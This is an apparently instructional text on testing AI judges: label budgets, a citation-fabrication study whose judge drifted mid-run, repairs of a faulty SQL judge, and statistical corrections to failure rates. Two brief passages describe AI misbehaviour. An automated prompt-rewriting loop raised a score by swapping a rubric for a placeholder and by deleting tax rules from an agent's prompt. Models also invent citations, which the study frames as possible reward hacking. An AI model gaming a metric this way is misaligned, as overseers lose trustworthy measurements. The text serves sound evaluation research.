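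A weak judge can still carry information. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, once the panel has learned to reverse its verdicts. Disagreement from weak judges can also indicate that a case is difficult. With unlimited labels, adding a judge can never make the best possible combination worse, because the panel can ignore that judge.

Labels are limited, though, and even Li's smallest benchmark used 175 of them to fit the panel. Zhu and colleagues point out that testers must divide their labels among ranking the judges, fitting each way of combining them and choosing among the fitted panels. Choosing takes more labels when there are more panels to compare, for the same reason that validating the best of ten judges takes more probes than validating a single judge.

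The gain is also small in absolute terms. A penalty of 0.013 corresponds to giving the correct answer a typical probability of 98.7%, and 0.006 to 99.4%. Li measures the quality of probabilities and notes that dropping weak judges can improve plain accuracy. Testers who need only a pass or a fail therefore have less to gain from a full panel, while those who send uncertain cases to people may have more to gain. Testers who use a full panel no longer choose its members by their scores, but they still choose how to combine the verdicts and where to put the cutoff. They should register those choices and test the finished panel on fresh probes, as they would a single judge.

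## A worked example: the citation judge that passed its threshold

In November 2026, Zain Naboulsi published *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a registered study of when language models invent references. The study relies on a judge to decide whether each reference is real. Naboulsi set a pass threshold in advance, and the judge cleared it with 96% agreement. His later checks found serious weaknesses that this test was unlikely to reveal.

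### What the judge had to decide

Naboulsi wanted to know whether models fabricate more citations after post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) and whether asking for sources makes this worse. He registered his plan on 27 May 2026. Twelve open models then answered 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine, each under four different prompts. Their 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations.

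A program called the verifier first looked up the citations in databases of papers and court opinions. It labelled 21.7% of them REAL, 42.9% FABRICATED and 35.4% UNVERIFIABLE. These labels were unreliable because the verifier couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one its databases don't cover. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of citation checkers, that language models with lookup tools make a similar mistake. They tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13% of real references when working from memory and 43% when it could use a lookup tool.

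Naboulsi therefore added a judge, a language model that could search the web up to three times per citation. It chose one of three labels:

- REAL means that the work exists and the citation identifies it, even if a detail such as the year or the spelling of an author's name is wrong.
- FABRICATED means that the judge found positive evidence that the work doesn't exist, or that the citation mixes up different works, for example by giving one paper's title with another paper's authors.
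- UNVERIFIABLE means that the searches settled nothing, or that an error stopped the judge from investigating.

In the main study, the judge examined only the 31,980 citations that the verifier hadn't labelled REAL. A fixed rule combined the two labels:

| Verifier's label | Judge's label | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | Not asked | REAL |
| FABRICATED or UNVERIFIABLE | REAL | REAL |
| FABRICATED or UNVERIFIABLE | FABRICATED | FABRICATED |
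| FABRICATED | UNVERIFIABLE | FABRICATED |
| UNVERIFIABLE | UNVERIFIABLE | UNVERIFIABLE |

### The 50-citation check

The registered plan required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels, counting all three labels separately. Naboulsi labelled 50 citations from a pilot study without seeing the judge's verdicts. The verifier and judge together matched 48 of his labels (96.0%, 95% interval 86.5% to 98.9%). The verifier alone matched 23 (46.0%), so adding the judge clearly improved agreement.

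Of the 50 citations, 44 were REAL. A constant judge that called everything REAL would have scored 88%, and the pipeline's lead of four citations isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). A lead of four gives that p-value only if the pipeline got every real citation right and caught four of the six fabrications. Catching four of six supports only a claim that sensitivity is at least 27%.

The threshold was also easy to reach with this sample. A judge that caught one fabrication and called the other 49 citations REAL would have scored 45 out of 50 and passed. To beat the constant judge at the usual 5% significance level, the pipeline had to catch all six fabrications without a false alarm. Catching five without a false alarm would have given a p-value of 0.063. The sample was large enough to show that the judge was better than the verifier, but it had too few fabrications to show that the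 judge could detect them reliably.

### The 150-citation check

Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from the main study, chosen to include many more fabrications. He drew them from four groups and weighted the results to reflect the whole collection. The pipeline's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for the constant judge. The pipeline was right on 57 citations that the constant judge got wrong, and wrong on 21 that the constant judge got right. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference (p < 0.0001).

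The pipeline caught 57 of the 73 fabrications, a recall of 0.781. Its precision was also 0.781, so about one in five citations that it called fabricated were not. Accuracy varied widely between groups:

| How the citation got its label | Label correct |
|---|---:|
| The judge overruled the verifier and said REAL | 43 of 45 (96%) |
| The judge said FABRICATED | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| The verifier said REAL and the judge never looked | 12 of 20 (60%) |

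Nearly all of the judge's REAL verdicts were correct, even though it overrules a strict checker. Its more common mistake was to call a real citation fabricated.

The least accurate of these groups contained the citations that the judge had never examined. Eight of the 20 were fabricated, half of the 16 fabrications the pipeline missed. Naboulsi had let these citations skip review to save money once the judge had passed the 50-citation check. He had some evidence for doing so, since in the pilot the disagreement rate on citations the verifier called REAL was only 4.3%. The plan required a recorded amendment if the rate went above 8%, and here it was 40%.

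Naboulsi recorded the amendment before the main analysis. To correct the problem, he sent the judge 6,852 of the 8,860 citations it had skipped, leaving out those that couldn't change the result for their answer. The judge labeled 26.8% of them fabricated. Among answers with at least one citation, the share containing a fabrication rose from 50.6% to 56.3%.

The correction had a much larger effect on one of the study's main comparisons. Post-trained models fabricated more when the prompt asked for citations than when it simply asked for a long answer, and the correction increased this difference from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points. Skipped citations were most common in answers to the prompt that asked for citations, so the shortcut had missed more fabrications there. The corrected figure is still affected by the judge's errors, including its false alarms.

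### Why 96.0% and 71.9% can't be compared

The two figures come from different tests, so the lower one does not by itself show that accuracy fell. About 12% of the pilot citations were fabricated, while about 45% of the main study's citations were something other than REAL. The same pipeline, if it accepted every real citation and caught two thirds of the rest, would score 96% on the pilot's mix and 85% on the main study's.

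The pilot's citations also came from one commercial model, while the main study's came from twelve open ones, which may make different kinds of mistakes. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, note that the European Medicines Agency requires confirmatory trials of a medical test to use the patients the test is intended for. The equivalent for this judge would have been to validate it on citations from the twelve open models.

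The labelling was stricter in the later check as well. Naboulsi labelled without seeing any evidence the pipeline had gathered, because it might have drawn him towards the pipeline's answer. In medicine, this danger is called incorporation bias. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, a test can look too accurate if the experts who decide the true diagnosis know its result.

Sensitivity and specificity are easier to compare across the two mixes. Measured sensitivity was higher in the later check, at 78% compared with 67%, while errors on real citations rose from 0 of 44 to 21 of at most 77. These figures are still a rough guide, because the earlier check had only six fabrications and the later sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of verdict.

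### The judge changed during the run

Naboulsi also discovered that the judge's verdicts had shifted while it worked through the 31,980 citations. The records had no timestamps, so he used the order of the verdicts in the output file and divided the run into three periods:

| | First 16,500 | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdicts with no recorded checking | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
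| REAL | 46.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| FABRICATED | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| UNVERIFIABLE | 16.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

In the middle period, the judge gave far more verdicts without checking anything. It later went back to checking, but the share of FABRICATED verdicts stayed about 13 percentage points above its original level. The mix of models, prompts and question types hardly changed between periods, so it can't explain the shift. Skipped checks can't explain it either, because the share rose by just as much among the citations that the judge did check. Naboulsi couldn't establish the cause.

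To separate a change in the judge from a change in the citations, he had the judge re-examine 500 citations near the end of the run, 250 from each of the first two periods. The judge changed its verdict on 81 of them, mostly to or from UNVERIFIABLE, and only nine switched between REAL and FABRICATED. Of the 79 citations originally labelled UNVERIFIABLE, 43 became FABRICATED and 16 became REAL. Among the citations from the first period, the share called FABRICATED rose from 33% to 44%. Since the prompts and citations were identical both times, the model, its search tools or the web pages it found must have changed.

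A shift like this distorts a comparison most when it affects the groups differently. Naboulsi found no clear sign that it varied with the prompt (p = 0.12) or the stage of training (p = 0.83). A third test, based on how much checking the judge recorded, found a difference between prompts. He gave that result less weight because the amount of checking depends partly on how hard a citation is to find. The 500 re-examined citations included only about 62 per prompt in each period, so he could have missed a moderate difference.

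Each period contained nearly the same mix of prompts, which partly protected the study from drift in the judge. If the judge had finished all the answers to one prompt before starting the next, its drift would have looked like an effect of the prompt.

The 50-citation check came before all of this, and no test before use could have detected a later change. Other hosted models have changed in similar ways. When Kim and colleagues ran their citation benchmark in May and again in September 2026, the share of real references wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 12.7% to 16.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

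### What UNVERIFIABLE meant

Under the judge's prompt, UNVERIFIABLE could mean either that the judge had searched and found no clear evidence or that errors or access limits had prevented a proper search. When the judge examined the 6,852 skipped citations, it labelled 188 UNVERIFIABLE, and in 45 of these its explanation mentioned a blocked page or similar obstacle. The true number of obstructed searches may be higher, because Naboulsi could count only those where the judge mentioned the problem. The label was more common for medical citations (3.6%) than for other scientific ones (2.2%), probably in part because medical publishers block access more often.

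Stahlmann and colleagues describe a similar distinction in medical testing between a scan that is too blurred to read and a clear scan that shows something between healthy and diseased. Doctors can usually repeat the blurred scan if the blur has nothing to do with the disease, but the clear borderline scan is a valid result. Similarly, a judge can retry a blocked page or a person can open it, but a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that the citation is false.

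When verdicts are reduced to pass or fail, no single rule suits both meanings of UNVERIFIABLE. Counting it as a fail means treating real papers behind paywalls as fabrications, especially in medicine, while counting it as a pass lets well-disguised inventions through. *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test*, a review of blood tests for measles antibodies, shows how large the effect of such a choice can be. In six studies, between 2% and 30% of results were equivocal. Counting them as positive raised sensitivity by up to 35.3 percentage points, and counting them as negative raised specificity by up to 36.5.

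Naboulsi's combination rule had already settled part of this choice. The judge returned UNVERIFIABLE about 4,360 times in the main run, but only about 1,555 citations kept that label. The other 2,800 or so became FABRICATED because the verifier had labelled them that way, and they make up about 15% of all citations whose final label was FABRICATED. The prompt told the judge to reserve FABRICATED for cases with positive evidence, but the combination rule undid much of the effect of that instruction.

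The effect also depended on the subject. Of the roughly 1,555 citations that stayed UNVERIFIABLE, 1,524 were legal. The verifier labeled a legal citation that it couldn't find in CourtListener, a database of US court opinions, as UNVERIFIABLE rather than FABRICATED. Uncertain legal citations therefore usually stayed UNVERIFIABLE, while uncertain medical ones usually ended up labeled FABRICATED.

The main analysis left out answers that cited only UNVERIFIABLE sources. Naboulsi repeated it with those citations counted as fabricated, and his main result barely changed. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base ones in the main analysis, and by 48.4 points more in the repeat. The small change is reassuring about the 1,555, but the repeat doesn't test what would happen if the 2,800 were treated as uncertain. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in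 Radiology* recommends reporting indeterminate results in a separate row and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy. A separate row for the judge's UNVERIFIABLE verdicts would have shown the 2,800.

### One annotator

Naboulsi alone labelled the citations. By his account, a similar project, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), used several annotators with doctorates for each subject, and none of them saw the verdicts they were checking. That project looked for correct answers that models had reached through invalid shortcuts.

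His plan required two annotators and a kappa of at least 0.7 only for a fourth label, which was meant for real works that don't support the claim they are cited for. The judge's prompt never included this label, so the requirement never applied.

A second annotator would need to know how to check a legal citation. Otherwise, disagreements could reflect inexperience rather than unclear rules. The judge's verdicts on legal citations are also the most doubtful. It had no access to CourtListener, and it settled almost half of the legal citations after one search, calling 90% of those REAL. One search may confirm that a case exists without confirming the volume and page number, which can point to a different case. The judge may therefore have missed many fabricated legal citations, and the study leaves this unresolved.

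### What a better registration would have required

The 8% limit was the most useful part of Naboulsi's plan because it identified a specific risk and committed him to act on it. The other problems needed similar rules.

The plan should have set separate minimums for fabricated and real citations, and included enough citations of each kind to test whether the judge met them. It should also have required a statistically clear lead over a constant judge. Both sets of citations should have come from the twelve models in the main study, under all four prompts, and at least two people should have labelled them without seeing the pipeline's evidence.

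The test should have covered the whole pipeline as it would run, including citations that the judge would skip. Any later change, even one made only to save money, should have required a new test. Naboulsi mentions that in an earlier run, two ways of sending requests to the judge produced different distributions of verdicts, so even a change in how requests are sent should require a new test.

UNVERIFIABLE should have been two labels, one for "searched and found nothing" and one for "could not search". The plan could then have required a retry or a human check for blocked pages, and stated how unresolved citations would count in the final result.

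Finally, the plan should have required a timestamp on every verdict, a random order of citations and a fixed set of test citations for the judge to re-examine every few thousand verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a similar check on frozen examples whenever someone replaces a judge. The test set must be large enough to show a real change. At the rates Naboulsi found for the first period, 50 test citations would have shown about six verdicts changing to FABRICATED and one changing from it, which could easily be chance (p = 0.125). With 100 citations, the numbers would have been about 13 and two (p = 0.007), enough to justify stopping the run to investigate.

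## Diagnosing and repairing a judge that fails

When a judge misses its threshold, its score shows how often it erred but not why. Testers then move the locked probes into the working set to study every error.

Developers whose judge fails should first check that the judge itself made the errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated loops that rewrote prompts to raise a score. In one, the rewriting model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the 3s were closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been.

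In another case, a data-import bug had reversed some human labels. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses seemed to be raising false alarms, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Testers should read some raw replies and recheck labels before they change anything. They should also recheck some labels the judge agreed with, because correcting only the labels it disagreed with can raise its score but never lower it.

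### Reading the labels and the reasons

The table of fine labels shows which two labels the judge confuses most. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used a judge to sort faulty details in references into partly correct, fabricated, and copied from another source. A person agreed with the judge on 419 of 521 details (kappa 0.67). Most of the 102 disagreements concerned the type of publication or the identifiers of papers that exist both as a preprint and in a journal. Leaving out publication type raised kappa to 0.77. A clear rule for each case would probably help more than a general instruction to be careful.

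Testers should count wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately. For *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of how well models remember users, a linguist classified two judges' errors as too harsh, too lenient, or irrelevant to the binary verdict. If binary accuracy is the decision metric, the irrelevant errors don't need repair.

Grouping errors by probe type can reveal a single weak spot. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models check individual yes/no requirements against the work of AI agents. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 86% to 88% on three kinds of requirement but only 72% on requirements about tool use.

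The judge's written reasons can suggest why it failed. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an assistant was required not to reveal its hidden instructions. It refused to reveal a secret key, but mentioned the hidden rule in its refusal. The judge passed the reply because it checked whether the assistant had protected the key rather than the instructions.

The reason a judge states may not be what produced its verdict, especially if the judge gives the verdict before explaining it. Testers can check a suspected cause by removing the detail the judge mentions and running the case again.

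Changing one thing at a time shows which change helped. Wahi tried to improve a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. The original prompt matched the reference score on 25 of them. Four rounds of changes to the instructions gave 24, 25, 24 and 23 matches. The only change in the next round was to have the judge write its explanation before its score, and matches rose to 28. That is five more than the round before but only three more than the original prompt, so luck could explain much of the gain. A model had also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories.

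Diagnosis needs human labels as well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the clauses of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts, which is what matters for accuracy, did not increase. Rewriting the same number of other clauses hardly changed the judges' agreement with one another, so it mattered which clauses were rewritten.

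### A judge that rejected good database queries

The text-to-SQL audit by Liu and colleagues began when analysts complained that the judge kept rejecting plausible queries for reasons that proved wrong on a closer look. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It checked whether each query, written in the database language SQL, answered the question asked about a table of telecom customers.

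Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged as unfaithful. The published rates give these counts:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Faithful | 148 | 44 | 192 |
| Total | 184 | 50 | 234 |

The judge wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 faithful queries (77.1%). It agreed with the researchers on 34% of cases, when 32% would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.04. An outside annotator who saw neither set of verdicts matched the researchers' labels on 95.7% of cases, so faulty labels can't explain the result.

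The researchers chose most of the cases because they had been flagged, so the 77.1% isn't the judge's error rate in ordinary use. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 good queries. Its error rate on good queries is 10%, but someone who looks only at flagged queries will find it was wrong about every good one.

On 200 other queries, kappa was 0.42. Liu and colleagues call these a uniform random sample, but a later judge labelled 20% of them unfaithful, compared with about 10% of the accepted queries outside the first set. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the 200 probably also contain a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary use does.

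#### The "invalid grades"

Most of the wrongful flags had the same cause. The table records income groups with the codes A to E and z, where E means "other" and z means "not provided", and some entries are empty. When E, z or an empty entry appeared in the first ten rows of a result, the judge wrongly assumed that only A to D were valid and rejected the query for "including invalid grades", even though the question hadn't asked to exclude them.

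Liu and colleagues attributed 98 of the 148 wrongful flags (66%) to this invented constraint. They sorted the errors into seven classes by searching the judge's written reasons for typical phrases. A second coder's agreement with them was low (kappa 0.29), mainly because it grouped several small classes together as requirements that the question didn't contain.

They then merged the classes into two, invalid grades and everything else, and kappa rose to 0.47. They acknowledge that they hadn't registered this merger and chose it after seeing the disagreements. The second coder, which they call independent, was gpt-4o-mini, the model whose errors they were sorting. It also coded 68% of their 98 invalid-grade cases as invalid grades, so both codings attribute about 67 of the 148 wrongful flags, or 45%, to that cause. Invalid grades were clearly a common cause, but the 66% figure is uncertain.

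### Four new prompts

Liu and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, each separately, on the same 234 cases:

| Prompt | Good queries wrongly flagged | Bad queries missed | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Think step by step | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Define what counts as unfaithful | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Leave out the result rows | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Flag only a violation of a stated requirement | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

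Every change made the judge, which had flagged too much, flag too little. The best change removed the rows that triggered the error, but the judge then caught only about 17 of the 42 bad queries, compared with 36 under the original prompt. It was right on roughly 84% of cases, while a judge that passed everything would have been right on 82%.

It also corrected 93 of the 98 "invalid grades" errors. This doesn't prove that the rows caused those errors, because all 98 were on good queries, and any judge that was more lenient would pass more of them. The last prompt in the table kept the rows and also corrected 93.

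The researchers tested the reworded prompts on the same cases that had guided the diagnosis, which probably inflated the prompts' results. This doesn't weaken the conclusion that rewording wasn't enough, because even the best prompt fell far short. If a prompt had seemed to succeed, reusing the cases would have been a serious problem.

Other studies also found that changing the prompt shifts the balance of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found this with detailed prompts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, adding worked examples changed how readily judges reported violations but didn't consistently improve their agreement with people.

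### Replacing the model

Changing the model while keeping the prompt worked much better:

| Judge | Kappa on the 234 | Kappa on the 200 | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The 234 cases exaggerate the old judge's disadvantage because they are mostly ones it had flagged. The 200 are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large. Qwen, an open model the company runs on its own hardware, caught all 36 bad queries among the 200 and wrongly flagged 4 of the 164 good ones.

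All these figures count the middle label, MINOR-ISSUE, as FAITHFUL. This seems reasonable, since Qwen gave that label to 20 of the 200 queries and the researchers accepted all 20. But the choice affects how strict each judge appears. On a further sample of 382 queries, Qwen tended to answer UNFAITHFUL where Opus answered MINOR-ISSUE, which counts as a fail from Qwen and a pass from Opus. Those disagreements would disappear if MINOR-ISSUE counted as a fail.

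#### The registered comparison

Liu and colleagues registered a comparison on those 382 queries to choose between Qwen and Opus. The two judges disagreed on 96 queries, which two researchers labelled independently, differing on only three before discussion. Their agreed labels matched Qwen on 57 and Opus on 39. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the result was inconclusive. The 95% interval for the difference in kappa ran from −0.20 to 0.28, which did not rule out an important advantage for either judge. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would have required about 380 disagreements.

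The lead of 57 to 39 also depends on the sampling. The sample included every query that Qwen had flagged or marked as having a minor issue, but only about a fifth of those it had labeled faithful. The sample therefore underrepresents cases where only Opus reported a problem.

The company chose Qwen for routine work because it costs about 1/300 as much as Opus. That is a sound reason when the evidence shows no clear difference in accuracy, but it doesn't mean the two are equally accurate.

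### Why adding the weak judge hurt

Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the old judge and pairing it with gpt-5.4-mini, which had a kappa of 0.63 on its own. Flagging a query only when both judges flagged it gave a kappa of 0.57. Flagging it when either judge did gave 0.07, because this rule brought back nearly all the old judge's false alarms.

The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, of which gpt-5.4-mini got 142 right and the old judge got 12 right. The published error rates imply that gpt-5.4-mini made 24 errors in total, so the old judge was right on half of the queries that gpt-5.4-mini got wrong. But nothing distinguished those 12 cases from the other 142, so someone would have had to review all 154 to find them.

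Liu and colleagues suggest two checks before adding a judge. Its agreement with human labels should be clearly better than chance, and its disagreements with the existing judge shouldn't nearly all go in the same direction. The disagreements between gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen split 12 to 7, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

### What unanimity added

The researchers then combined gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus. They accepted a verdict only if all three agreed and sent the rest to a person. Kappa on the accepted verdicts was 0.79, but this rule left 10.3% of the queries undecided.

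When the three judges decided every query by majority vote, kappa was 0.73, barely above Qwen alone. Most of the gain from requiring unanimity therefore came from setting difficult cases aside. The published figures imply that majority voting made about 17 errors on all 234 queries, and that about 10 of the 210 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Setting aside the other 24 queries avoided roughly seven errors, but a person reviewing only those queries would miss the remaining ten.

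Adding the old judge as a fourth member raised kappa to 0.83, but all four agreed on only 29% of queries, so people would have had to decide the other 71%.

Asking Qwen or Opus to think step by step is simpler than the three-judge rule and did as well, raising each model's kappa to 0.79 with no queries left undecided. These results again come from the best of several prompts on the same 234 cases, and their intervals overlap widely with those for the original prompt. Still, a team would do well to test this change on fresh cases before paying for three judges.

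Unanimous judges can also be wrong on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. People also disagree on many of these sentence pairs, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on clearer tasks.

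### AutoRefine: a better judge or a different mix of errors?

An automated repair can also replace one kind of error with another. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that rewrites the prompt for a judge that evaluates code changes. A model compares the judge's verdicts with known outcomes, such as whether the code passed its tests, and proposes edits to the prompt. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.

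Shahidi and colleagues tested two judges on 85 held-out code changes, 13 of which had failed their tests. One judge returned only pass or fail, while the other scored five weighted checks and applied a cutoff. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Judge | Failures caught | Share of its fails that were right | Good changes passed | Scott's pi |
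|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass/fail, before | 38% | 80% | 99% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, after | 73% | 53% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Scored checks, before | 50% | 42% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Scored checks, before, with a new cutoff | 69% | 35% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Scored checks, after | 64% | 68% | 95% | 0.60 |

After calibration, the pass/fail judge caught nearly twice as many failures, but almost half of the changes it rejected were good. The percentages are consistent with about nine errors before calibration and ten after, so the total barely changed, but fewer errors were missed failures and more were false alarms. That is an improvement if a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. The result for the new prompt also comes from a single run.

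The judge with scored checks improved on both kinds of error. The fourth row is a control that shows the effect of moving the cutoff while keeping the old prompt. With a different cutoff, the old prompt could catch as many failures as the new one, but it wrongly failed about four times as many good changes. The new prompt therefore made the judge better at telling good changes from bad.

A judge that returns only pass or fail has no cutoff that testers can adjust. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) suggests that testers ask such a judge for a score instead and apply the cutoff themselves. They can then see whether a repair does more than make the judge stricter or more lenient.

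#### When the evidence is missing

Both judges in the table could compare each change with the version the company had adopted. In another experiment, Shahidi and colleagues withheld that version. They gave a second model, the "teacher", the true outcome and the rest of the judge's evidence, and asked it to explain the outcome or abstain. The teacher abstained on 12 of 13 failures and on none of the 72 successes. The failing code looked correct, and only the hidden tests revealed the fault.

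People did no better. Two teams of engineers who didn't know the outcomes reviewed 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained. One team recognised only two of them as incorrect, and the other only three. Rewording the prompt can't give the judge evidence it doesn't have.

### Testing the repair on fresh probes

A repaired judge needs to be tested on new probes because the repair was fitted to the old ones. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 repositories until the judge matched the reference scores on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 16 matches among the 39 repositories not used for tuning. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores themselves, since people scored the first 15 repositories and a model scored the rest.

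The fresh set should include the old trap in new forms. For the SQL judge, testers could write pairs of probes about other columns with unusual codes. One question in each pair should ask for every value and the other should ask for the codes to be left out, so that a query that includes the codes is right for the first and wrong for the second.

Ordinary cases and other known traps belong in the set too, because a repair can break something that used to work. When Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated another judge on recent code changes, its agreement with the true outcomes rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 new changes but fell from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 changes from an older version of the workflow.

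The replacement SQL judges also did worse on unfamiliar material. They wrongly flagged 7.5% to 17% of good queries on the finance questions in BIRD, compared with 1.6% to 4.7% on the company's own 234 cases. In one recurring error, similar to the invented rule about grades, the judges flagged queries for not first confirming that a value, such as a particular year, existed in the database.

Fuller column descriptions reduced gpt-5.4-mini's false alarms on BIRD. On Spider, another public benchmark, they raised gpt-4o-mini's false-alarm rate from 11.0% to 15.9%. A repair that works for one judge therefore has to be tested again on another.

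### Choosing a repair

The evidence supports a simple rule, which is to choose the repair by the cause of the errors:

| What testers find | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Qualified people can't reach the right verdict from the judge's input | Add the missing evidence, or send these cases to someone who has it |
| Most errors come from one misread rule or one misleading input | A new prompt, or remove the input |
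| The judge handles most of the task but overlooks one part | A narrower question about that part |
| Errors have many causes, or a new prompt only reverses their direction | A new model |
| Qualified people still disagree when they have all the evidence | Human review, with a clearer definition of the verdict |

A new prompt is worth trying once or twice on the working set. Testers should keep it only if it reduces one kind of error without increasing the other unacceptably. If it only makes the judge stricter or more lenient, more rewording is probably not the best use of their time.

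Trying another model is often cheaper than writing another prompt. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, running all 234 labelled cases would cost about $7 with Opus and about two cents with Qwen. Testers already have the labels, which are the expensive part. But the best model depends on the task. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of 18 judges on coding agents' work but fifth on research reports.

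A narrower question helps only if it is about the part the judge overlooks. In one set of half-complete answers from *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, GPT-4.1 recognised about 46% as incomplete with a general rubric. Splitting the answer into separate claims lowered this to 16%, because every claim was correct and nothing pointed to what was missing. Splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the answer raised it to 87%. Similarly, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that dividing a general rubric into parts doesn't necessarily make a judge agree more with human raters.

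If a new prompt, a narrower question and a new model all fail to bring the judge up to the threshold on fresh probes, people should make the final decision on the kinds of case it still gets wrong.

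## Using a judge after it passes and testing it again

A judge that passes its test still makes errors, which bias any failure rate calculated from its verdicts. Testers can correct the rate if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the kind of outputs it grades. Both can change when the judge or the outputs change, so a pass doesn't last indefinitely.

### Correcting a reported failure rate

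Solving the earlier formula for the reported failure rate gives the true one:

true failure rate = (reported failure rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge reports that 18% of outputs fail, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true failure rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. The numerator subtracts the 10% failure rate that this judge would report for a flawless model. The denominator is the judge's Youden's J, and it corrects for the judge shrinking true differences in failure rate to 80% of their size.

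The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues adapted it to language-model judges in work presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the reported rate. If *R* is the reported failure rate, *F* the corrected one and *n* the number of outputs graded:

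variance of *F* = [*R*(1 − *R*) / *n* + (1 − *F*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / (number of good labelled cases) + *F*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (number of bad labelled cases)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the 18% comes from 10,000 outputs, and testers measured the judge's rates on 100 good and 100 bad cases. The three terms inside the square brackets are about 0.000015, 0.000729 and 0.000009. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most outputs are good. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 17%. Treating the two 90% figures as exact would give an interval of 9% to 11%, which is far too narrow.

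Grading more outputs would barely narrow the interval, but labelling 500 good cases instead of 100 would narrow it to between 7% and 13%. For small sets of labels, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each class, which changes the original interval to about 2% to 16%.

The method was tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across six models, its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

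#### Why adversarial error rates don't belong in the formula

The formula works only if the judge errs on the graded outputs as often as it did on the labelled cases. Adversarial probes break this condition because testers design them to cause more errors. If the same judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% on adversarial probes, using those rates in the formula turns the reported 18% into −40%. A smaller mismatch is harder to notice. A sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85% would give about 5%, half the true figure.

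The formula's rates should therefore come from the separate random sample of ordinary outputs. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as reply length, Lee and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately to short and long replies and then averaging the results.

#### A different mix of good and bad outputs

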